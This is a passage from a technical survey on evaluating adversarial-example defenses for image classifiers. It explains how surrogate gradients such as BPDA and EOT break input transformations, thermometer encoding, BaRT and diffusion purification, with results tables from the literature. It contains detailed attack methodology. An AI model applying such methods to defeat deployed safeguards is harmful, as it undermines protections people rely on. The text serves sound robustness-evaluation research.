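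A brief search found no theorem showing when a surrogate gradient with respect to the input leads to an adversarial example. Recent theory, such as *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025), is mainly about training. The nearest result is a theorem in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which covers attacks on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The attacker computes gradients on a pruned version of the model. The proof includes a term for the mismatch between the pruned model's gradient and the corresponding part of the full model's gradient, but then assumes it is zero. Someone evaluating a defense doesn't know how large that mismatch is, and for now can only find out by testing the surrogate on the defense itself, for instance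 by comparing its gradient with finite changes in the loss.

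## Approximating image transformations and discrete encodings

Many defenses try to remove the attacker's changes by altering the image before classifying it. Some of these alterations hardly hinder an attacker who treats them as the identity when computing gradients. Others move pixels around or combine many steps at random, and a poor surrogate for these can make the defense look twice as robust as it is.

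### Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five image transformations as defenses on ImageNet photographs in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Bit-depth reduction rounded each pixel to 3 bits, or 8 brightness levels. JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, discarded fine detail. A third defense averaged the network's predictions over random crops. The remaining two rebuilt the image, either from a random subset of its pixels or from small patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of these two to their being random and non-differentiable.

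In the main experiments, the attacker knew the network's weights but not that a defense existed, so the attacks targeted the undefended network. Under these attacks, the network correctly classified 40–60% of images with random cropping and 30–40% with each of the two rebuilding methods.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defenses with full knowledge of them. The identity surrogate was enough to circumvent bit-depth reduction and JPEG, but the rebuilding methods required BPDA combined with EOT. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, whose length is 1% of the image's.

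The identity works even on such coarse rounding because it approximates the rounding's average effect over many pixels. Eight levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, and a perturbation of 1% changes a typical pixel by only one or two steps, so most pixels round to the same level as before. But a pixel pushed across a threshold jumps by 36 steps. The rounding therefore deletes most of the perturbation and greatly magnifies the rest. These two effects roughly cancel in the average, for the same reason that rounding averaged over random noise is the identity.

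The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the success on JPEG by the closeness of the compressed image to the original. The structure of JPEG gives a better reason, one that concerns derivatives. JPEG splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform $T$, which rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, from the average brightness to the finest checkerboard detail. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds it to a whole number, and then reverses the other operations. With the step sizes on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the result is

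$$g(x) = T^{-1} D\,\mathrm{round}(D^{-1} T x)$$

If the evaluator uses the identity for the rounding alone and differentiates everything else exactly, the derivative is $T^{-1} D D^{-1} T$, which is the identity again. So treating the whole of JPEG as the identity is no cruder than treating only the rounding that way. (The colour channels are a slight exception, since JPEG also averages them over neighbouring pixels.)

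### Thermometer encoding and an attack on blended codes

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a list of $l$ zeros and ones whose $k$-th entry is 1 if $x > k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Thermometer Encoding* to stop networks from responding to small changes in a nearly linear way, a behavior that many researchers then blamed for adversarial examples. They reported that it raised the best accuracy under the strongest known attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

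The code changes only in jumps, so an attacker can't use PGD directly. The designers built an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For every pixel, it gives each permitted brightness level a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and feeds the network the weighted average of the levels' codes. This average varies smoothly with the scores, so the attack can follow a gradient. The attack gradually makes the weights more uneven and finally picks the level with the highest score.

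Athalye and colleagues instead kept the real code on the forward pass and used a ramp for each entry on the way back:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

Rounding $\hat\tau$ up gives the real code. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn every entry into 0.) The ramp's derivative is 1 for entries that are switched on and 0 for the others, so a pixel's surrogate gradient is the sum of the network's gradients over its switched-on entries.

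This surrogate is quite crude. With ten levels, a pixel at 0.62 and a limit of $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255), the pixel can move between 0.589 and 0.651, so the attacker can only switch off the sixth entry. The surrogate still adds up the gradients of the first six entries, including five that can't change.

BPDA still reduced accuracy to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$ on a network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training, and to 1% at half that limit. LS-PGA left 50% accuracy on the same network at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

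### Training against a weak attack

The main claim of about 80% came from combining the encoding with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, in this case generated with seven steps of LS-PGA. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, but BPDA lowered it to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD and no encoding gave about 50%, so the defense was less robust than the method it was supposed to improve on.

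This can happen because adversarial training is only as good as the attack inside it. Ideally, training would lower the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. In practice, it lowers the loss at the perturbation $\delta_A$ that some attack $A$ happens to find, and

$$L(x+\delta_A,\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

When the attack is strong, the two sides are close, and lowering the left side also lowers the right. When the attack is weak, the network can make the left side very small while the right side stays large. It learns to classify the images that LS-PGA produces, but training does little to change its behavior on the worse images that LS-PGA misses.

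Evaluating with LS-PGA then hides the problem, since the network was trained on that attack. In the designers' own results, adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, further than LS-PGA did. This hinted at the problem, because an attack that doesn't take the defense into account shouldn't beat one designed for it.

Athalye and colleagues attribute the poor result to the weak attack used in training. That explanation fits the numbers, but retraining the thermometer network on images from the BPDA attack would test it directly by showing whether accuracy recovers to 50%.

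### Replacing a component on both passes

LS-PGA resembles an attack that replaces the encoding in both directions. Its network receives blends such as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, which never occur in the real system. Athalye and colleagues didn't explain why replacement on both passes had weakened their own attacks so much, but the formulas suggest an answer. With $g$ for the real component, $h$ for its smooth replacement and $f$ for the network, the two attacks follow

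$$\text{BPDA: } J_h(x)^\top\, \nabla f\big|_{g(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{both passes: } J_h(x)^\top\, \nabla f\big|_{h(x)}$$

BPDA and an attack that uses $h$ on both passes share the same derivative of the replacement, $J_h$, but they evaluate the network's gradient at different points. BPDA evaluates it at the image the network will really receive. The other attack evaluates it at $h(x)$, so it follows the exact gradient of a different model, $f(h(x))$, and is effectively a transfer attack.

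A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let $g$ round to the nearest whole number, let $h$ be the identity, and let the loss after rounding be

$$f(u) = u + 2\sin^2(\pi u)$$

At whole numbers the second term vanishes, so the real loss is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the slope of the loss function there is always 1. Between whole numbers, the function has bumps of height 2. Suppose the attacker starts at $x=0$ and can go up to 3. BPDA evaluates the slope only at whole numbers, so it always gets 1 and moves to $x=3$, where the real loss is 3. The attack that uses $h$ on both passes climbs the first bump and gets stuck at $x \approx 0.525$. It computes a loss of about 2.5 there, but the real component rounds this point to 1, where the loss is only 1.

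The bumps represent a network's behavior on inputs it never sees in normal use, such as blended codes. Training does not keep the loss sensible on these inputs, and an attack that searches for a high loss will tend to find them. The attack also gets no correction from the real model while it runs. If the two models disagree about an image, BPDA's next gradient reflects the real model's output, whereas this attack keeps increasing the wrong function.

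Replacement on both passes can be acceptable when $h(x)$ stays very close to $g(x)$ and the network behaves similarly at both, because the two gradients then nearly coincide. JPEG at moderate quality is one example.

### Differentiable versions of JPEG

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, built a version of JPEG that an attacker can differentiate. All the steps of JPEG that matter for the picture are linear except the rounding, which they replaced with

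$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is the nearest whole number. The two functions differ by at most 0.125, at the points halfway between whole numbers. The approximation still jumps there, but by 0.75 instead of 1, and it has a slope nearly everywhere else.

That slope is $3(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^2$, which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 next to a jump. The identity gives every coefficient the same weight, but the cubic function gives more weight to those close to a jump. At quality 25, the step size is 32 for a block's average brightness and 198 for its finest detail. If an attacker changes each pixel by one brightness level, no coefficient can move by more than 8. A fine-detail coefficient of 6 would have to reach 99 before it stopped rounding to zero. The identity passes that coefficient's gradient on in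 full, whereas the cubic function multiplies it by about 0.003. For a coefficient of 45 with a step size of 32, which is fairly close to a jump, the factor is about 0.5.

This difference between surrogates can alter a sign step with JPEG, unlike with per-pixel rounding. JPEG rounds coefficients, and each pixel's gradient is a sum over all 64 coefficients of its block, so weighting the coefficients differently can change the sign of that sum.

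Shin and Song used their approximation in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images with real JPEG compression. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, taking ten steps and changing each pixel by at most 1/255. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model used to compute the attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
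| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Bare network | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| Approximate JPEG, quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| All four combined | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Against JPEG compression at quality 25, an attack that ignores the defense leaves 52.0% accuracy, while one that includes the approximation leaves 12.9%. The same images are nearly harmless to a network without JPEG. An attack can therefore be very effective against one setting of a transformation and nearly useless against another, which matters for any defense that picks its settings at random. Combining gradients from all four models gives an attack that works moderately well against each of them.

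The baseline here is an attacker who ignores the compression, so the experiment doesn't show that the cubic function is a better surrogate than the identity. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) compared networks that had cubic or straight-through rounding in a JPEG layer and found that both hurt performance. But those networks were being trained to classify images, and a surrogate that works better for training may not give a stronger attack.

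The cubic version also stops resembling JPEG when the compression is very strong. *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023) compared it with a standard JPEG program on an example image. At quality 50, the two outputs differed by about 2 brightness levels on average (a signal-to-noise ratio of 43.13 dB). At quality 1, the typical error grew to about 32 levels (18.05 dB), four times the usual perturbation limit of 8. Reich's own version kept the error at quality 1 to about 4 levels.

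*Differentiable JPEG* (2024), which grew out of the same work, improves on earlier versions by modelling operations they left out. Real JPEG also rounds its table of step sizes down to whole numbers and clips both the table and the final image to a fixed range. Including these operations improved the match by 3.47 dB on average, which reduces the typical error by about a third. The paper also offers a straight-through variant and takes the strength of its adversarial attacks as evidence that the gradients are good.

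*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses straight-through rounding for a different purpose. It adds perturbations to personal photographs that are meant to survive JPEG compression and prevent anyone from training a deepfake generator on the photographs. The paper describes its layer as a way for the optimizer to learn which frequencies survive. But if the backward pass replaces only the rounding with the identity, the backward pass through JPEG as a whole is almost exactly the identity and carries no such information. Any preference for the surviving frequencies would have to come from the forward pass, which produces the compressed image at which the network's gradient is computed.

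JPEG compression still hinders some attacks. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos note in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that it disrupts attacks with barely visible perturbations particularly easily.

### Barrage of Random Transforms

Attackers had beaten the individual transformations, so a natural next step was to combine many of them. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposed BaRT, a defense that draws several transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order before classifying the image. The pool includes blurs, noise, colour shifts, crops, swirls and JPEG compression. According to NVIDIA, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 57.1% of ImageNet images under attack, 24 times the figure for earlier defenses.

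Raff and colleagues tried to account for obfuscated gradients by using EOT for the randomness and BPDA for the transformations. For BPDA, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and differentiated that network on the backward pass. This looks more careful than using the identity because a trained network, unlike the identity, can represent a blur or a crop.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested whether these learned replacements worked. Many of BaRT's transformations are differentiable, so the researchers could compare attacks using the replacements with attacks using exact gradients. They rebuilt the defense with a pool of 26 transformations, applied ten at a time, and trained a ResNet-50 on the transformed images. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a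 ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks differed only in their gradients, and each took 40 PGD steps with EOT and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Gradient used in the attack | Full defense (26 transformations) | Differentiable subset (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Learned replacement networks | 52.32 | 65.28 |
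| Identity for everything | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact where available, learned elsewhere | 25.24 | – |
| Exact for everything | – | 26.06 |

On the full defense, measured robustness falls from 52.32% to 25.24% when the attacker uses exact gradients wherever they exist. The comparison is cleanest on the differentiable subset, where exact gradients lower accuracy by about 61 points, the identity by 46, and the learned networks by only 22. The confidence intervals are all narrower than ±0.3 points, so random variation between runs can't explain these gaps.

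Using the learned networks would also mislead someone comparing two versions of the defense. The differentiable subset appears 13 points more robust than the full defense with these networks, but the two differ by less than a point with the best available gradients.

### Why the learned networks did worse than the identity

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four causes. The first is that the replacement networks can't represent some transformations at all. In each network's first five layers, an output pixel depends on input pixels up to two places away, and in the final layer, up to one place away. Information can therefore travel at most $5\times 2+1=11$ pixels in any direction, on images 224 pixels wide.

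Suppose a crop removes 40 pixels from every edge and stretches the remaining 144 back to 224. The top left corner of the result comes from a point 40 pixels away in both directions. Only output pixels in a central square about 62 pixels wide, less than 8% of the image, come from points within the network's receptive field. The network cannot learn to produce the other pixels correctly, and the backward pass assigns their gradient to the wrong input pixels.

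Crops and swirls are the only transformations in the differentiable subset that move pixels, but if the defense picks ten of the 21 transformations at random, about 74% of its draws include at least one of the two. However, the identity handles moved pixels no better than the learned networks do, so the networks' limited reach can't be the only reason the identity outperforms them.

The second possible cause is poor training. The networks learned to minimize the difference between their output and the real transformed image, and all of them reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, but the attacker can change a pixel by at most 16 levels.

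Even a much smaller error would guarantee little about the derivatives. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(500x)$ to a function raises the mean squared error by only 0.00005 but changes the slope by up to 5. A replacement with such ripples, which the identity lacks, can match the original function's values almost perfectly and still have a slope of the wrong sign.

The third suggestion concerns the networks' training images, which were untransformed photographs. During an attack, the fourth transformation in a sequence receives an image that the first three have already blurred, recoloured or cropped, so the network replacing it has to supply derivatives for a kind of image it was not trained on.

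Finally, errors may build up along the sequence. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all ten transformations, so one bad replacement or many mediocre ones can spoil the result. As a rough model, suppose each replacement rotates the gradient by 30 degrees, in a direction unrelated to the others. One such error leaves three quarters of the guaranteed gain from a step. After ten, the cosine is about $0.87^{10} \approx 0.24$, so the surrogate is 76 degrees off and the gain is down to about 6%. The identity ignores every transformation, but composing ten identities gives the identity, and most of the pool (noise, blurs and colour changes) leaves pixels roughly where they were.

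The experiments didn't separate these causes. Repeating the comparison without crops and swirls would show how much the limited reach matters, and training the networks on partly transformed images would test the third suggestion. Even without those experiments, the lesson for an evaluator is to differentiate every step that can be differentiated and use surrogates only for the rest. Running the identity alongside a learned surrogate also takes little extra work, and here it would have revealed that the supposedly better surrogate was the weaker one.

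### How far the result carries over to the original defense

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a re-implementation of BaRT because the original model's designers, who helped with details, couldn't release their code or weights. The re-implementation left out a few transformations, including one with a patented algorithm and another that was too slow. Imagenette has ten classes instead of ImageNet's thousand, and its accuracies count only the top guess, so the 25% isn't comparable to the original 57.1%.

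The "exact" gradients are exact only for a slightly modified version of the original defense. The differentiable subset includes JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colours, both of which involve rounding. The researchers approximated the rounding with Shin and Song's cubic function and used that smooth version on the forward pass too.

These differences leave the original model's robustness unknown, but they don't make its original evaluation reliable. The re-implementation used the same replacement architecture, whose receptive field is just as small on ImageNet photographs. A brief search found no re-evaluation of BaRT on the full dataset from 2025 or 2026 that would settle the question.

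Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that future defenses of this kind should use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate them reliably and combine them with adversarial training. In the rebuilt BaRT, the non-differentiable transformations added no measurable robustness, which weakens the objection that this rule would exclude useful transformations just because they are hard to test. The 25.24% for the full defense is only an upper bound, since the attack still relied on learned networks for the transformations it couldn't differentiate. In a second experiment, better sampling and optimization in the attack reduced the accuracy of a tuned defense of this kind to about 6%.

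## Gradients through purification and test-time optimization

Some defenses run a long computation on every input before classifying it. One kind uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps. Other defenses optimize the image or the network for each input until an auxiliary loss is low. Evaluators struggle to backpropagate through these computations even when every step is differentiable, so they have often used shortcuts that made the defenses look much stronger than they were.

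### Memory, vanishing gradients and time

Suppose the defense changes the image in $N$ steps with Jacobians $J_1,\dots,J_N$, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss at the final image. The exact gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top\, v$$

Each factor depends on the intermediate values inside the network at that step. Automatic differentiation normally keeps all of these values in memory, but a GPU can't hold them for a hundred runs of a large diffusion network.

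Multiplying so many factors also causes numerical problems. Over a hundred steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% per step leaves less than 0.003% of its length, while stretching it by 10% per step makes it about 14,000 times longer. PGD's sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's overall length, but rounding errors can flip the signs of entries that shrink faster than others.

Even with enough memory, these attacks are slow. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) needed about 75 seconds for one attack step on eight purified copies of an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, an attack of 100 steps with 16 copies per step takes about four hours per image, unless it succeeds early.

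### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, and classifies that image instead. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.031$. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because of the computation required and vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by using BPDA for the search, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

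Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, has a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. To classify an input $x$, the defense uses gradient descent to look for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. An attacker with no limit could succeed by replacing a 3 with a 7, so the low success rate almost certainly means the gradients were broken.

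Athalye and colleagues first tested the idea behind the defense, which is that the generator produces only harmless images. They used a change of variables to leave out the defense's search, choosing $z$ directly to minimize

$$\|G(z)-x\|^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. This attack always found an adversarial example, with an average distortion of 0.0027 compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong.

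But Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect and moves the images slightly, which is enough to spoil the attack. BPDA on the real system succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. The imperfect search may protect the remaining images, or BPDA may have missed adversarial examples that exist. The 55% figure is consistent with both explanations, so a surrogate's partial success is weak evidence that a defense is partly robust.

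### Three ways to differentiate diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defense, in 2022. It first scales the image down slightly and adds Gaussian noise $u$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;u$$

A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, usually 100 for CIFAR-10. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 and pixel values ran from −1 to 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels, compared with 8 for the attacker's changes. Denoising is meant to restore the object in the picture but not the attacker's changes.

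The DiffPure paper computed gradients with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction to get the gradient. The method saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. But Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the result depends on how well the numerical solver performs. If the reconstructed images are slightly off, the derivatives are computed at the wrong images.

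Lee and Kim proposed a shorter surrogate process that ordinary automatic differentiation can handle. It might denoise in 10 large steps instead of 100 small ones. The attack uses the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes and then tests the resulting image on the real defense, so it is effectively a transfer attack. The surrogate is a coarser version of the same calculation, so its output should be fairly similar to that of the full process. This makes replacing a component on both passes more reasonable here than it was for thermometer encoding, where it was a bad idea.

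In principle, checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The evaluator stores only the image after each step, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the values needed for its derivative. This uses roughly the memory of a single step plus the stored images, and requires one additional run of the purifier.

Kassis and colleagues collected results for these methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table also covers GDMP, a guided variant that nudges the image towards the original input during denoising. Each accuracy is a percentage, measured by purifying the final attacked image once. The earlier checkpointing result comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

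| Gradient used in the attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ignores the purifier | – | 90.06 |
| BPDA | – | 75.59 |
| Adjoint method | 70.64 | – |
| Shorter process | 48.28 | 24.53 |
| Checkpointing, Liu and colleagues | 62.11 | – |
| Checkpointing, Kassis and colleagues | 48.05 | 19.53 |

For GDMP, replacing BPDA with the shorter process lowers the measured accuracy by 51 points. The attacks also differ in their number of steps and random samples, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, so a gap of a few points means little. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, about the same as the best results in the table.

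Surprisingly, the earlier checkpointing attack did 14 points worse than the approximate short process. *ADBM* (2024) had already judged both the short process and another early checkpointing attack insufficient.

### Faults in supposedly exact gradients

Kassis and colleagues traced the poor results to mistakes in how earlier attacks computed the gradients. One mistake involves the diffusion network's time input, which indicates how far denoising has progressed. A popular software library stores this time in a different numerical format from the one that checkpointing code is likely to use. Small rounding differences accumulate, so the backward pass runs the network at slightly wrong times. On one CIFAR-10 image with 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient.

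An error of 100% doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one. If the two gradients had the same length, an error of that size would put them 60 degrees apart, which slows an attack without stopping it. We can't work out how much the attack is weakened from the size of the error alone.

In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the original input affects the result through two paths: as the starting image and through the guidance at each step. Earlier code differentiated only the first path, so its gradients were incomplete. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default.

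Omitting the guidance path from the gradient matters most for MimicDiffusion, a defense that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, because the attack then has no meaningful gradient. The defense's reported accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance path, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

They found another mistake in the code of DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024. The code ran the purifier with its normal step size but computed derivatives as if the steps were twice as large, which is closer to BPDA than to an exact gradient. On one image, the difference between the resulting gradient and a correctly computed short-process gradient was about as large as the short-process gradient itself. But the short process is also an approximation, so this comparison doesn't establish which gradient gives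 the stronger attack.

The other faults involve randomness. Earlier attacks averaged over few random draws, which makes gradients noisy. Code that draws fresh noise on the backward pass can also make a guided purifier's gradient inaccurate. Plain DiffPure is unaffected because the added noise drops out of the derivative. The GPU's choice of algorithm can also vary between runs, but this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

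Kassis and colleagues measured these faults mostly by their effect on the gradient of a single image. They didn't reintroduce the faults one at a time and measure robust accuracy, so we don't know how many percentage points each one accounts for. The combined effect seems to be large. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which purifies the final image 20 times and counts it as broken if any copy is misclassified. They reported robust accuracy of 56.25% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. With the corrected gradients, the same test gave 30.86% and 10.55%.

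A faulty exact gradient can even be worse than an openly approximate one. In a test with ten copies at each attack step, DiffHammer's version of the full gradient left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, BPDA left 32.81%, and the corrected gradient left 17.19%. (DiffHammer's figure comes from a somewhat different attack, so the first two are roughly equal.)

### Purifying an image more than once

DiffPure's label for an image can change from one run to the next. Suppose that it misclassifies a given image with probability $p$. If an attacker submits the image $n$ times, the chance of at least one error is

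$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an adversarial image has a $p=0.1$ chance of fooling the classifier after each random purification, an evaluation that purifies it once will probably count it as safe, but at least one of ten independent submissions will succeed 65% of the time. A login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spam filter often can't stop a sender from trying again.

Kassis and colleagues therefore compared two rules. One counts an image as broken if any of its purified copies is misclassified, and the other only if the majority vote over the copies is wrong. The table shows robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The attack checks the copies at every step, for up to 100 steps, and stops when it succeeds, so it has many chances even with one copy per step.

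| Copies | DiffPure, any error | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any error | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

The any-error figures should be compared with the same figures for unattacked images, which the paper doesn't give. It reports 89.06% clean accuracy for DiffPure, but that figure is based on one copy per image. If the defense misclassifies an unaltered photograph 5% of the time, it will misclassify at least one of ten copies about 40% of the time without any attack. Some of the drop from 35% to 17% may therefore come from random errors. Such errors are still a problem for a spam filter, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adversarial perturbations.

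Voting largely removes rare errors. If each of ten copies has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six are wrong is about 0.015%. If each has a 60% chance, that rises to 63%, slightly worse than a single copy. To beat the vote, the attacker has to make each copy more likely wrong than right, which requires a gradient that closely matches the purifier's average behavior. This may be why attacks with poor gradients do so badly against voting. With a ten-copy vote on DiffPure, accuracy is 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% under an attack using the corrected gradient.

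The corrected gradient also outperforms the short process in this test, 39.45% to 43.75%. Kassis and colleagues call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. The difference is 11 images out of 256, with no error bars, so it is suggestive at best. The short process remains a reasonable approximation for DiffPure.

With voting over 128 copies, DiffPure still classifies about 48% of the attacked images correctly, though one prediction then takes about 27 seconds of GPU time instead of 5. Like the original 70.64%, this figure is an upper bound, but it is better supported because it comes from an attack with corrected gradients and 128 random draws per step.

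### Changes that the denoiser doesn't remove

Kassis and colleagues then used a different kind of attack that replaces the 8/255 limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It passes the image through a series of learned filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, producing smooth changes spread over many pixels. Denoising removes such changes less easily than pixel-by-pixel noise. Against DiffPure and GDMP with majority voting, the attack left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet.

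This suggests that diffusion purification offers little protection against an attacker who cares only whether a person would notice the change. The result doesn't lower the 48% figure, because the two attacks are allowed different sets of images.

The paper also states as a theorem that gradient attacks make the diffusion model itself generate adversarial images. The proof shows that averaging exact gradients over many random draws estimates the gradient of the expected error rate, but not that following this gradient leads to a high error rate. The case against diffusion purification therefore depends on the experiments.

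*TARO* (2026), a follow-up, confirms that the smooth-change attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy. It also reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, but that claim comes from the defense's designers. One of their checks reuses attack images computed against a different purifier, which are much easier to withstand than an attack designed for the new one.

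### Optimization at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine defenses that adapt the image or the network to each input. The original evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all nine. The table lists six of them, with accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy of the same classifier without the defense.

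| What the defense does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Denoises with a learned model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion of an attack | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
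| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Four of the nine defenses, including three in this table, made an already robust classifier less robust. All nine slowed classification, by factors of 2 to 518.

BPDA with the identity often works poorly on these defenses because a loop of many steps can do a lot that the identity ignores. For the defense in the first row, Croce and colleagues found a simple improvement. The usual surrogate is the classifier's gradient at the final purified image. They instead averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images $x_1,\dots,x_K$:

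$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla f\big|_{x_k}$$

The attack pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong label, and with 1,000 iterations it reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The reported 51.02% came from a single-step attack on the undefended classifier, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the averaging.

The denoising defense in the second row is differentiable, but its designers had used the identity as a surrogate for the denoising computation. Computing the exact gradient is feasible because the defense takes only ten denoising steps. Croce and colleagues computed it, averaged it over 200 random draws, and reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7% with ten attack steps.

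The defense that raises the summed loss runs 20 optimization steps. The re-evaluation used only 5 steps when computing the adversarial images, still with BPDA, and then tested them on the full defense. For the strongest classifier, this left 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for images computed without the defense. Lee and Kim later used the same idea in their short process for diffusion models.

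Surrogates can be irrelevant when the loss itself is unhelpful. A defense that raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction can't change that prediction, except through rare numerical errors. It can only flatten the loss around the image. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, and accuracy under that attack was 66.6% with or without the defense.

### A defense that reported resisting BPDA

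Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, proposed a defense designed to make surrogates fail. It turns each input into an adversarial example for a small auxiliary network, then gives the result to a classifier trained on such images. The transformation starts from a random point and takes 13 signed gradient steps, changing each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and Zheng reported 82.9% accuracy on clean images, 80.2% under the strongest of several BPDA attacks, and 78.1% under a transfer attack.

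The transformation has an odd mathematical property. Each step moves a pixel up or down by a fixed amount and clips the total change, so apart from clipping at black and white,

$$g(x) = x + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ changes only in jumps. Wherever $g$ has a derivative, that derivative is the identity. BPDA with the identity therefore uses the exact derivative almost everywhere, but it misses the jumps in $c$, which can be far larger than the 8 levels available to the attacker.

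Xiao and Zheng also replaced the sign function in each step with a smooth curve. This attack worked when the transformation had at most two steps and almost always failed when it had more than four. They attribute the failure to approximation errors that build up from step to step. This is plausible, but it concerns a weakness of the attack, so adversarial examples may still exist. Their attack with a learned replacement network had almost no effect.

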